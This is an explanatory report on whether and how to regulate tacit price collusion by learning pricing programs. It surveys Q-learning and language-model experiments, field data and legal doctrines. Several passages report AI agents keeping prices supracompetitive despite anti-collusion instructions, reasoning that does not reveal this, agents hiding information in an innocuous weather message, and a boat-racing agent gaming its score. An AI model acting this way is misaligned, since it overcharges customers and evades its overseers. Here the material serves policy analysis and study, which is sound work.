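# Regulating harms that learning systems have shown in the laboratory but not yet in use

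## The problem of harms known only from experiments

Many companies let software set their prices. Some of that software is a learning system, which develops its behaviour from data or trial and error without its makers writing every rule. In computer simulations, researchers have placed several such programs in one market, each with the goal of earning as much as possible for its own seller, and watched prices settle above the competitive level. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea to around 2015, and competition lawyers have argued about it for most of the time since.

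De Cooman (2025), in *A tale of obsession*, writes that after ten years of research, collusion by pricing programs acting on their own "remains unnoticed in an actual market setting". Competition law covers collusion only where there was a meeting of minds, so most writers have concluded that these programs would escape it, and many have proposed reforms. De Cooman thinks that theory, experiments and field data point towards a risk without establishing it, and that it is premature to call the law inadequate before anyone knows how often such collusion occurs or which kinds of pricing program firms use. The chapter proposes supervised trials to find out.

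Matthew Michaloski, an assistant attorney general in Utah, told an American Bar Association meeting in March 2026 that fully autonomous collusion would be "a tricky one to do anything with" under existing US law (May, 2026, *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws’ reach, Utah enforcer says*). Michaloski said that such collusion may not exist yet but that "it may be very close", though he had no technical knowledge of how close. He suggested that legislation could follow once someone had credibly observed it in the real world. De Cooman and Michaloski would both wait for better evidence, but Michaloski already expects existing law to fail when that evidence arrives.

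Some harms are known only from the laboratory, where researchers have produced them in simulations or controlled tests, and have not yet been observed in ordinary use. Pricing is the most developed example, but there are others. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who chase rising prices. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites an experiment in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocuous message about the weather.

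### How a program arrives at a strategy nobody chose

The simplest kind of learning pricing program sets a price, records the profit, and updates its estimate of how profitable that price is in that situation. It occasionally tries a different price. Over many thousands of rounds, it comes to choose mostly the prices that earned high profits. The owner sets the goal, which is usually profit. A profit figure does not show whether the money came from serving customers better or from a rival's reluctance to undercut, so a program that learns from that figure alone will pursue either.

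Computer scientists have long seen this gap between the goal they wrote down and the behaviour they had in mind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases. In the best known, researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game with the game's score as its reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never completed the course, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

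Another of their cases is closer to pricing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting brings a higher payoff in any single round, but both players do better over time if both cooperate. Agents that learned independently defected continuously. When researchers built agents that took account of how their own actions would change the other's learning, the agents arrived unprompted at tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then retaliates against betrayal. Agents in a follow-up project found a form of extortion that human theorists had identified only within the previous fifteen years. Two sellers who meet in the same market every day play a roughly similar game, with undercutting in the place of defection. If they cooperate, their customers face high prices. But learning does not automatically lead to cooperation,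 as the independent learners show, and much depends on how the agents learn.

In an ordinary cartel, managers meet, agree on a price and charge it, and a court can trace the harm back to that decision. When a firm uses a learning system, people choose the software and its goal, and perhaps decide how often it can change prices and whether anyone will check on it. But they don't choose its strategy, and quite possibly nobody at the firm knows what it is. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the open legal question as how to assign liability "when no human formed the intent to collude". Any legal rule has to work with the decisions that people did make.

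### What "not seen in the wild" can mean

The statement that nobody has seen autonomous collusion in a real market is consistent with three possibilities. The behaviour may not occur outside the laboratory, it may occur undetected, or firms may not yet make much use of the systems capable of it.

The argument that pricing programs do not coordinate in real markets rests on the differences between those markets and simulated ones. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a survey of competition authorities' work, lists several. A program needs time to learn, and its experiments might cause the firm prolonged losses. Real markets keep changing, which can disrupt any coordination between programs. Firms differ in their costs and software design, so a price that suits one may not suit another. Businesses and other stakeholders told Japan's competition authority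 that parallel conduct arising from pricing algorithms was "somewhat unrealistic". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the economist Gytautas Karklius gave similar reasons to a London panel summarised in the Competition Law Association's *When Codes Collude* (2026), adding that human oversight can disrupt coordination.

These are doubts about external validity, or whether an experimental result holds outside the experiment, and careful experimenters share them. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulates sellers of AI computing whose costs suddenly fall. In one highlighted version, the sellers passed on only part of the saving, and average welfare under the strategies they learned was lower than in the competitive reference case. But the paper declines to conclude that the simulated sellers colluded, or that anything similar happens among real providers.

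The shortage of cases is weak evidence against undetected collusion. When programs learn to match each other's high prices, investigators don't have the emails and witnesses that human conspirators leave. They have only the prices, which also rise when costs or demand do. An outsider would need to know what prices competition would have produced in the same market, and would often need access to the software. Italy's competition authority lacked that access in a case about how Amazon's marketplace chooses which seller's offer to feature. The OECD notes that the authority could only feed the algorithm controlled inputs and watch the responses, which may not show how it works overall or how it will behave after further learning. Authorities also bring cases only against conduct that the law forbids, so if autonomous collusion is lawful, one would expect no prosecutions however common it is.

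Economists do have field data, but descriptions of it can seem to conflict. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial", whereas *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) calls direct evidence on whether algorithms facilitate collusion "still scarce". Both can be right, because it is much easier to show that prices rose than to show why. Prices may rise after firms adopt pricing software for reasons unrelated to learned collusion, for instance because one seller can now react faster than the rest. The CMA sees no overall consensus in the research and is actively screening markets for algorithmic collusion.

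The remaining possibility is that capable systems have mostly not arrived. Italy's authority reported in 2024 that airlines flying between the mainland and Sicily and Sardinia still set prices mainly by rules and human control, with little artificial intelligence. The CMA wrote in March 2026 that the current reality of AI agents "may be modest", despite heavy investment. On the buyers' side, France's Autorité de la concurrence found in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) that agents that can make purchases for shoppers were not yet available in France. Findings like these go out of date quickly. One of the main obstacles to autonomous collusion, the long and costly training in each market, applies much less to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites the argument in an earlier study by Fish and colleagues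 that these models are already trained on broad data, so a firm can use one to set prices without training it for its own market. This reason for thinking that collusion does not occur may therefore hold only for an older kind of program.

The right response depends on which of these is true. If real markets prevent the behaviour, a rule against it brings costs and no benefit. If collusion is already happening undetected, customers overpay for every year of delay, and regulators most urgently need access to data and software. If the systems that would cause the harm are coming but not yet in use, regulators have some time to prepare, but the lack of harm so far is no reassurance, because those systems were absent. The answer may also differ between markets. A simulation can show that a behaviour is possible, but a regulator cannot tell from it alone which of these situations a given market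 is in.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who has to decide on such evidence can err by restricting systems that would have done no harm, or by waiting while harm accumulates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious damage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes up an earlier statement of the same dilemma, which warned that measures adopted on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary".

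A little arithmetic makes the trade-off easier to see. Let p be the probability that the laboratory behaviour also occurs in the wild, H the net harm that a rule would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the rule if it does not. Restricting is the better bet when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If H and C are equal, the regulator needs p to be above one half. If H is nine times C, p only needs to be above one in ten. This crude calculation shows why people who agree about the experiments can still disagree about the law. Experiments mostly help to estimate p. They help much less with H, which depends on how many real markets have the right conditions, or with C, which depends on what pricing software does for buyers when it works well. The CMA credits the software with lower business costs and quicker responses to changes in supply. C also depends on the rule, and is far smaller for an order to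 keep records than for a ban.

The inequality leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which many people favour. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them on AI regulation in general. The investor Martin Casado would depart from existing rules only once we understand the marginal risks of AI compared with those of earlier computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". Waiting is reasonable if evidence arrives in the meantime, but Casper and colleagues doubt that it will. Some effects are hard to study in a laboratory, so researchers neglect them. Companies also hold much of the relevant information and disclose it selectively, so postponing transparency rules because the evidence is weak can prevent better evidence from emerging.

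Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. The comparison is imperfect because by 1965, when a cancer doctor urged the US Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence", researchers had already followed large numbers of real smokers. Nobody has comparable evidence on pricing programs that collude by themselves. But the argument about disclosure does not depend on the analogy. It supports rules whose first purpose is to produce evidence, and because such rules restrict little, they are justified under the inequality even when p is low.

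Rules also differ in when they apply. Some apply before any harm occurs, as when a regulator requires a test, prescribes a design or forbids a product. Others apply afterwards, when a prosecutor seeks a fine or a customer sues for compensation. Rules that apply afterwards spare harmless systems, and they deter careless firms as long as those firms expect to be caught. But someone must prove harm, and a laboratory demonstration has no victims. Rules that apply beforehand don't require a victim, but officials must justify burdening every firm to prevent something that may never happen to any of them.

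### The legal terms

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road separately lease learning programs and tell them to maximise profit. Over a year, both stations' prices climb well above their old level. Whether drivers have a claim depends on what they would have to prove.

Price fixing usually requires an agreement. In the European Union, that means some form of communication and a sense of mutual commitment, which courts describe as a meeting of minds or a concurrence of wills. A firm may lawfully adapt to what its rivals do, or what it expects them to do, as long as it decides independently. On these facts, the stations decided independently. In 2019, Brazil's competition authority dropped a case over airlines' alleged use of algorithmic pricing because it had no evidence of an explicit agreement, according to Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities*.

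*Intent* is a state of mind, usually the aim of causing a result or the knowledge that it will follow. The station owners intended to make money, which is not an offence. But a lack of bad intent does not always protect a firm. Eve Meurgey of the CMA told the London panel that companies using pricing algorithms may be breaking competition law "whether they actively intend to or not".

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The drivers would no longer need to show a meeting or a plan. They would ask what a careful owner would have known about such programs and what checks that owner would have made. Baker McKenzie reports that Mexico's competition authority was considering this approach in May 2026. Under it, a company that supplies pricing software could be liable for collusion it did not prevent, even if no one proved that it intended the collusion.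 Laboratory demonstrations could matter a great deal here, because a published experiment can make a harm foreseeable.

*Strict liability* also removes the need to prove carelessness. Whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. The drivers would still have to show that harm occurred and that the programs caused it, which may be the hardest part when nobody has confirmed the behaviour in a real market.

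The *burden of proof* determines which side must prove a fact, and how convincingly. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden loses. If the drivers must prove that the programs colluded, the stations win when the evidence is unclear. If a law instead required the stations to prove that their software was safe before using it, they could not use it on the same evidence.

The experiments on pricing programs come next, followed by the data from real markets and then the legal tools. The first of these tools depend on finding an agreement, an intention or a lack of care in what people did. The rest, which apply before harm occurs, are precautionary standards, audits, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) and supervised trials.

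## How pricing programs learn to collude in experiments

### The pricing game

Most of the experiments take place in the same simple market. Two sellers, such as the petrol stations in the earlier example, set their prices at the same time, see what they sold and earned, and then set prices again, for hundreds or even millions of rounds. Their products are similar but not identical, so a seller that cuts its price gains some of its rival's customers but not all of them. Economists often describe such demand with a logit formula. If seller i charges pᵢ, the share of potential customers who buy from it is

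qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp(a₀/μ) + Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ)].

Here aᵢ is the quality of seller i's product, a₀ is the appeal of buying from nobody, and μ measures how different the products seem to customers. The sum runs over all the sellers. If each unit costs cᵢ to supply, the seller's profit in a round is (pᵢ − cᵢ)qᵢ.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave both sellers a quality of 2 and a cost of 1, with a₀ = 0 and μ = ¼, and several later studies reused these numbers. The competitive benchmark is then about 1.47, the static Nash price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. A single owner of both businesses would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. Moving from the competitive benchmark to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit per round from 0.2229 to 0.3375,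 and raises the share of potential customers who buy from neither seller from 6 percent to 27 percent.

Any price above the competitive benchmark is supracompetitive, and there is a standing temptation to undercut it. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each. If one cuts to about 1.60 while the other stays put, it earns 0.355 in that round, a tenth more. But the other seller can respond. Suppose it would answer any cut by charging the competitive benchmark for ever. Write C for the profit from holding the high price, D for the profit in the round of the cut, and N for the profit at the benchmark. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Holding the price pays if

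δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N),

which here comes to (0.355 − 0.323)/(0.355 − 0.223), or about 0.24. So a seller that gives even moderate weight to the future has no reason to cut. When rivals keep prices high in this way, by watching and answering each other without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. The theory shows only that such an outcome can last. The same repeated game also allows competitive pricing and much in between, and the theory does not tell us where a given pair of programs will end up. For that, researchers have to run them.

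### Learning by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues' programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. Each program keeps a table of numbers, written Q(s, p). The state s is the situation, here the two prices from the previous round, and p is a price the program might charge next. The number is the program's current estimate of all the profit that would follow, with later profit discounted by δ. After each round the program revises one entry:

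Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit just earned. The new state s′ consists of the prices both sellers just charged, and max Q(s′, p′) is the table's highest number for that state across all prices p′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

The last term lets a program learn not to undercut its rival, even though nothing in its code refers to rivals or retaliation. A program that undercuts from 1.78 gains about 0.032 in that round. If the rival then lowers its own price, the new state is worse for the program, and the table's highest entry for that state falls. Once that entry is more than 0.034 below the value of continuing at 1.78, undercutting has a lower value in the table than holding the price.

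Each program tries out prices on a fixed schedule. In round t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where β is a small positive number, so it starts by choosing entirely at random and ends by almost always choosing the best price in its table.

Calvano and colleagues let each program choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive benchmark to just above the monopoly price, which gave 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries. The programs started with no knowledge of demand and exchanged no messages. Each combination of settings was run for 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Reaching that point took at least several hundred thousand rounds, which is one reason to doubt that the result carries over to real markets.

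To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ).

Here π is the average profit per seller once the programs have settled, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive benchmark and πᴹ is the profit at the monopoly price. An index of 0 means competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and in the main case it was 0.85.

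When both programs settled on the same price, the most common one was 1.78. Two sellers at that price earn 0.3230 each, so the index is

(0.3230 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.87.

The price is only about 21 percent above the competitive benchmark, but it brings the sellers 87 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn.

High profits alone do not explain why neither program undercut the other, so Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both carry on. The other program cut its own price in the next round. Where both had been charging 1.78, it dropped its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. Economists call the responding program's temporary cut a punishment. In more than 95 percent of cases, it left the program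 that made the forced cut worse off, typically by 3 or 4 percent of its discounted profit.

After a small forced cut, both programs priced even lower in the next round before returning to the old price. This fits a price war set off by the first cut better than a simple drift back to the resting point. Calvano and colleagues also tested programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, and programs that give little weight to future profits, which lose little by being punished. Prices were close to competitive in both cases. With the discount factor δ at 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and the coarse grid of prices could account for about 0.12 of that.

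The programs still colluded, though less, in markets where collusion is harder. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It was 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and just under 0.60 when a firm entered and left the market at random.

People playing similar games seem to find it harder to collude in larger groups. Calvano and colleagues quote a 2013 review by Potters and Suetens, which found that tacit collusion was frequent among two human sellers, rare among three and "almost never" present among four or more. By that standard, an index of 0.56 with four programs is remarkable. But Calvano and colleagues also cite later experiments, including one by Friedman and colleagues (2015), in which three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs did. These comparisons are between studies with different designs, so they only weakly support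 the idea that programs collude better than people do.

### Punishment and mistake

A learning program can also charge too much because it has learned badly. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. They restricted output, which raises prices, and did so even more when they had no memory of what their rivals had done. Programs without memory cannot punish rivals, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to find their best strategy. They borrow the phrase "collusion by mistake" for such cases. The same mistake can occur when a firm's software ignores competitors while estimating demand and so underestimates how many customers a lower price would attract.

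It is risky to treat every high price in a simulation as evidence of learned collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) surveys several studies in which the outcome depended on technical choices. Abada and colleagues found that Q-learning programs did not collude if they explored enough. Lambin obtained high prices from a version of Q-learning with no state, in which programs have no record of a rival's price cut to punish. Eschenbaum and colleagues moved programs that had learned to collude in one simulated market to another, and the collusion broke down. However, these results don't account for the retaliation observed when a program was forced to cut its price.

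Customers pay the same inflated price whether pricing programs fail to learn that undercutting is profitable or learn to punish it, but the case for legal intervention is stronger when they punish it. One reason is that mistakes tend to correct themselves. A badly trained program loses its owner money by failing to undercut, and a competitor with better software can take its customers. Calvano and colleagues expect that firms would quickly drop programs that failed this badly. Punishment removes this safeguard because a seller that undercuts ends up worse off, so each owner does best to leave its program alone.

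The remedies also differ. Better training might correct a mistake, but it could make a program better at punishing its rivals. To weaken punishment, a regulator would examine how much information the programs have about each other's prices and how quickly they can respond.

To prove that two sellers coordinated, a claimant would want to show that each one kept its price high only as long as the other did. Calvano and colleagues could show this because they had both programs and could rerun events with one price changed. Someone with only a record of past prices would find it much harder, particularly if the programs had settled on stable prices and neither ever cut its own. Even a successful demonstration would establish tacit collusion, not an agreement.

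### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a copy of the language model GPT-4 set each seller's price in essentially the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each copy received its costs, up to 100 rounds of history including its rival's prices, and the notes it had written for itself the round before. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperation, retaliation, or that the rival was also a program.

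Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One warned the model against actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive options and pointed out that undercutting a competitor typically increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the warning led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the monopoly level. Few business owners would read either version as an instruction to fix prices. When asked, models given the warning also replied that lower prices sell more, so a difference in knowledge does not explain the results.

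To find out why the models held back from cutting prices, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from earlier points and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The notes therefore affected prices, and their references to avoiding price wars were part of the reason prices were high. Human managers may behave similarly. In a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which Fish and colleagues cite, managers with higher cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers undercut more often and earned less.

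The evidence of punishment is weaker here than for Q-learning. Fish and colleagues estimated how closely each model's price tracked its rival's price in the previous round. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, a rival's cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. Under the other instructions, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with reward and punishment, which seems fair, but the estimate rests on prices the models chose, not on a cut imposed by the experimenters. A 1-cent response to a 10-cent cut is also a mild deterrent, even if it persists for several rounds. The high prices are better established. Fish and colleagues collected these data in late 2023 and early 2024, and found the same result when they repeated the experiment with the much more capable GPT-5.2.

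### Sellers that differ

In these experiments the two sellers were usually identical, unlike most real competitors. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how differences between sellers affect collusion. They used a smaller open model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. They set each seller's patience by writing a discount factor into its instructions, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one meant to consider only the current round.

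Two patient sellers settled at an average price of $1.80, 22 percent above the competitive benchmark of $1.47. Two impatient sellers priced competitively. When a patient seller faced an impatient one, it could not rely on its rival to respond to future rewards, and prices settled 10 percent above the benchmark. When both sellers were patient but only one could see the other's past prices, prices were 7 percent above the benchmark.

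Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, and reported prices 36 percent above the benchmark with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. All three figures use the benchmark for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The last column of the table corrects for this.

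| Sellers in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues | Average price | Above the two-seller benchmark | Above the benchmark for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, one without the rival's price history | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
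| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

On the corrected figures, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did, and three charged $2.00, the monopoly price in a market of that size. Five sellers never met the test for stable prices, which required all their prices to stay within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds. Their figure is the lowest price in the final round, which was still well above the competitive level. More competitors seem to make coordination slower and less stable, as Keppo and colleagues conclude. But the experiment gives more reason to worry about markets with four or five sellers than the published percentages suggest.

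Other differences between sellers had mixed effects. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices never stabilized at a high level. They ended 2 percent above the benchmark if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8 percent above if it was still learning. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one barely changed the final price, which was 21 percent above the benchmark, but the pair took more than twice as long to reach it. The larger model held its price fairly steady early on, and the smaller one gradually followed.

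Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the work with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged an average of $2.31, 57 percent above the benchmark. That is so far above the monopoly price that, by the demand formula, two sellers charging it would earn only about 0.239 each, for a profit-gain index of 0.14. Customers paid far more while the sellers gained little, which looks more like a mistake than effective collusion. When one of the sellers was impatient, the average price fell to $2.00. Two sellers who both charged that would score 0.96 on the index, close to perfect collusion. Differences between sellers therefore lowered prices for both models, but with GPT-5-mini the lower price still allowed large collusive profits, so a regulator could not rely on variety among firms to protect customers.

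### Telling the program not to collude

Instructing a pricing program not to collude may not prevent collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, in a market close to the one Calvano and colleagues used. The models tended towards tacit collusion even when explicitly told not to collude, and their written reasoning did not reliably reveal it. Riemer and colleagues conclude that regulators should judge such systems by how they behave in tests (see the discussion of audits below).

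Keppo and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from GPT-5-mini. When they told the model to avoid collusion, two patient sellers charged about $1.04, barely above cost and 29 percent below the competitive benchmark. No self-interested seller would choose that price, so the model seems to have overreacted to the instruction.

The two experiments used different models and may well have worded the instruction differently, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that the effect of an instruction can vary widely between models. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out how it will behave, either. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user who wanted help with prices to collude with other sellers. It replied that it would not, and called such conduct illegal and unethical. A merchant could give the right instruction, receive this assurance, and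 still end up with a program that keeps prices high.

### What the newest experiments change

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Competition there should push prices almost down to cost, and with most conventional learning programs it did. After ten million rounds, prices had reached the competitive region in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include UCB, a method that learns only from its own profits. When two UCB programs competed, their prices stayed near the highest allowed, although neither program used any information about the other's price that could have helped it punish the other.

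The conventional programs included PPO, a widely used, more modern form of reinforcement learning. PPO moved towards competitive prices even with differentiated products, the setting where Q-learning had colluded. Results from Q-learning therefore don't generalize to all trained programs.

Language models could avoid competitive prices even in this harsh market, depending on how the researchers connected them to it. A model that set a price every round and saw the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high against a copy of itself. In another setup, the model saw a summary of past results and, once every 25 rounds, gave a set of probabilities from which the software drew each price. Two sellers using this setup moved towards the competitive price. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could miss the difference between the setups.

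Pairing different kinds of pricing programs did not reliably restore competition. In some pairings, a model that set a price every round chose a very high one, and its rival learned to charge somewhat less and take the customers. Occasionally the first model cut its price to win sales, then raised it again. The prices never settled, but both could remain above cost. Keppo and colleagues had found that mismatched programs undermined collusion, so the effect evidently depends on which programs are paired. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results because of its legal connotations.

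*Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small pilot that put a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, in the market Fish and colleagues had used, with one of their sets of instructions. In three of five markets, both sellers' prices settled in a band around the monopoly price, the study's criterion for collusion. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level. The researchers then continued each of the three collusive markets for ten more rounds, once with the original sellers and again with one or both replaced by fresh copies of the model. Prices were inside the band in all 30 rounds with the original sellers, in 9 of 30 with one seller replaced, and in 1 of 30 with both replaced.

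A court or regulator that ordered firms to wipe their programs' memories might not lower prices. Replacing a seller with a fresh copy broke up the collusion, but customers then faced even higher prices, because the fresh copies opened near the highest price in their instructions, which was above the monopoly price. Three markets are far too few to settle the point, but they do show that a language model can set high prices without having learned anything about its rival.

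## What data from real markets show

Economists who study real markets have to infer, often from prices alone, who used pricing software, when they started and what it did.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a government unit in real time. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records to study how margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) changed at stations that adopted such software.

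No public list of those stations existed, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarize the method under the same title. The team tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week when a break was statistically most likely. A station counted as an adopter if its breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

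Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that influences whether a station adopts but has no other effect on its margin. They chose adoption by the brand's headquarters, which may help its stations pay for new technology. They could not observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. The method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as the brand's general approach to pricing.

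Adopting pricing software raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average, but stations with no local competitor saw no increase. This suggests that the software did more than predict demand better, since better prediction should have helped those stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40 percent compared with markets where nobody adopted, while MSI's summary of a 2024 talk by Ershov gives 30 percent.

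In Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Assad and colleagues think the programs gradually learned that undercutting would not be profitable.

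The delay is better evidence for this than the faster reaction. Adopters were identified partly by how quickly they responded, so some of their speed results from how they were identified, though the difference between their responses to price cuts and to price rises does not. A competitive seller also tends to lower its price when a rival does, and the price record alone does not show whether the station that cut first ended up worse off.

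An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues (2020) describes one product on the market, Pricecast Fuel, from the Danish company a2i Systems. It trained on past sales and then adjusted as new results came in. Owners could also set a minimum price or a goal other than profit. The company advertised "learning algorithms", but the researchers never saw the software and did not know its exact specification. Other companies sold similar products, so many of the adopters probably had software that learned something. It may have learned how to discourage undercutting, or only how demand varies with the weather.

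### Faster sellers and simple rules

Pricing software at first lowered prices on Amazon. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (2025) that sellers who started using automatic repricing tools cut their own prices by 16.93 percent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. The tools' suppliers then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. When a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. In Musolff's model, the average price over the resulting cycle equals the monopoly price. But such cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

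These tools adjust a posted price in response to rivals, and their suppliers devised the resetting strategy. Musolff's results therefore show that software can lead competitors to charge more, but not that any program learned to do so. The difference matters a good deal to a court because there is a human decision to examine.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied online retailers, including sellers of medicines. Some could change their prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. The data recorded prices and their timing but not how the software worked, so they do not show whether the software learned. Brown and MacKay then built a model in which firms differ in how often they can change prices, and found that simple algorithms can raise prices even when every firm competes.

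Suppose that, in the market from the experiments, one seller sets its price once a week and the other has software that immediately picks whichever price earns most against it. The slow seller knows that the fast one will answer a low price with a low price and will partly follow a price increase. Its best choice is about 1.64, and the fast seller's reply is just under 1.55, both above the competitive benchmark of 1.47. The slow seller earns 0.237 a round and the fast one 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the benchmark. Neither seller punishes the other, and the software needs only a rule for finding its most profitable reply.

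MacKay and Weinstein argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) that this threat is in some respects more serious than collusion. A single firm with a better algorithm can start it, and it is likely to affect most markets where software sets prices. But the German results do not fit this account very well, because margins did not rise when only one station adopted pricing software.

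Other evidence from Amazon suggests that the effect of algorithms depends on the market. Zhao and Berman's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studied sellers who compete through advertising as well as price. It found that the association between algorithm use and prices became more negative as searching became harder for shoppers. Programs that coordinate on spending less on advertising might charge less as a result.

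### Other explanations for the German results

Fixed rules, which require no learning, could explain why margins rose only when every station adopted. If two stations' programs instantly match any price cut, neither station can win customers by cutting, so neither has much reason to try. If only one station has such a program, the other can still be undercut or compete as before. Price matching was already familiar in this market because Shell had introduced a matching policy in 2015. A fixed rule should take less than a year to work, but owners may have taken time to change their settings, and suppliers may have updated their products. People also take time to learn to coordinate.

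A shared supplier is another possibility. Harrington (2024) describes a2i's software as widely adopted in Germany, and the company offered it to several brands. If competing stations used the same product, its design or the data it pooled could have raised their prices. That would be closer to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier, than to programs independently learning to collude. But Clark and Ershov could not tell which software each station used, and they warn that the policy implications depend on whether competitors used the same product.

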